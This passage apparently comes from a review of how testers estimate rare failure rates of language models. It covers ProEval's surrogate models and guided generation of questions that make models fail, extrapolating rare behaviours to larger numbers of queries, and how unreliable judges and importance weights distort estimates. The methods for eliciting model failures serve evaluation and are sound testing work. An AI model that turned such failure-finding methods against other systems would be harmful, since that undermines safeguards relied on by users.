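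The method also misses failures that are new to the tested model. When Huang and colleagues build the Gaussian process directly from past scores, a question that every earlier model answered correctly has zero variance. The surrogate then predicts success with certainty, whatever the results on other questions, so testing that question appears to add no information. Results from dissimilar models can also make its estimates worse. Huang and colleagues found that a badly chosen source model could increase the error up to 100-fold, and they exclude models that don't resemble the tested one.

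In a summary of *ProEval* for lay readers, Huang and colleagues warn that small test batches can miss rare but dangerous mistakes. The second part of their method looks for failures by generating new questions that resemble ones the model probably gets wrong. When GPT-5 wrote the maths problems, up to 35% of these guided questions made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail, compared with 8% of questions generated without guidance. The lowest failure rate they report for unguided questions, across all the tested models and question writers, was 2.6%. Neither part of the method has therefore been tested on failures as rare as those in the token tests.

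### No agreed distribution of prompts

Researchers have no agreed distribution of prompts for language models, whereas a car maker can record how other drivers behave. Each study therefore uses its own. Kim and colleagues draw uniformly from templates, Wang and colleagues assume a certain share of attackers, and the studies with altered models use a fixed prompt or a list of queries.

The choice of input distribution can matter more than the sampling error. In the template where 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7, doubling the frequency of that fraction would raise the failure rate by about 80%. A tester can recalculate the weights for a different distribution, but has to know which one to use.

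Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask instead how the risk grows as a model receives more queries. According to Wang and colleagues, the method estimates the probability that each query in a sample elicits the behaviour, fits a statistical law for extreme values, and extrapolates to larger numbers of queries. It needs no proposal distribution, but it assumes that future queries resemble the sample. Unlike gusts of wind, users who want a model to fail will change their prompts once they learn what works.

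### Judges that err more often than the model

Testers can check maths problems against known answers, but they usually rely on another model to judge whether text is harmful or misleading. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags one good answer in 1,000. False alarms then far outnumber real failures, as in the earlier example of an unreliable failure detector. In principle, the tester can subtract the expected false alarms. But estimating p to within 10% requires knowing the false alarm rate to within about 0.1% of its true value, which would take more than a billion hand-checked good answers.

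Such error rates are realistic. Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the generator's reference answers were wrong for eight. On five of those, the tested model made the same mistake, so the automatic comparison counted a failure as a success. On one, the tested model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the comparison would count it as a failure. One such false alarm in 80 questions gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 1 in 3,200, is about 30 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

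Published violation rates are in the same range. Kim and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.2 Thinking violated the rules in 0.0559% of cases. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 2,000, a model that never broke a rule would appear to break one in 0.05% of cases.

In the example with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the judge would flag about 10,000 of ten million test answers, and 90 of those would be real failures. People could review all the flagged answers, though it would take a lot of reading. A method that learns its proposal from the flags needs this review earlier, because about 99% of the flags are false alarms at first, and the proposal would learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly flags.

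Importance sampling increases the error that each false alarm adds to the estimate. In the example with the minus sign, a wrong answer has a weight of 0.00002 and a correct one has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags one correct answer in a test of 1,000, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 200 times the true failure rate. Reviewers should start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights.
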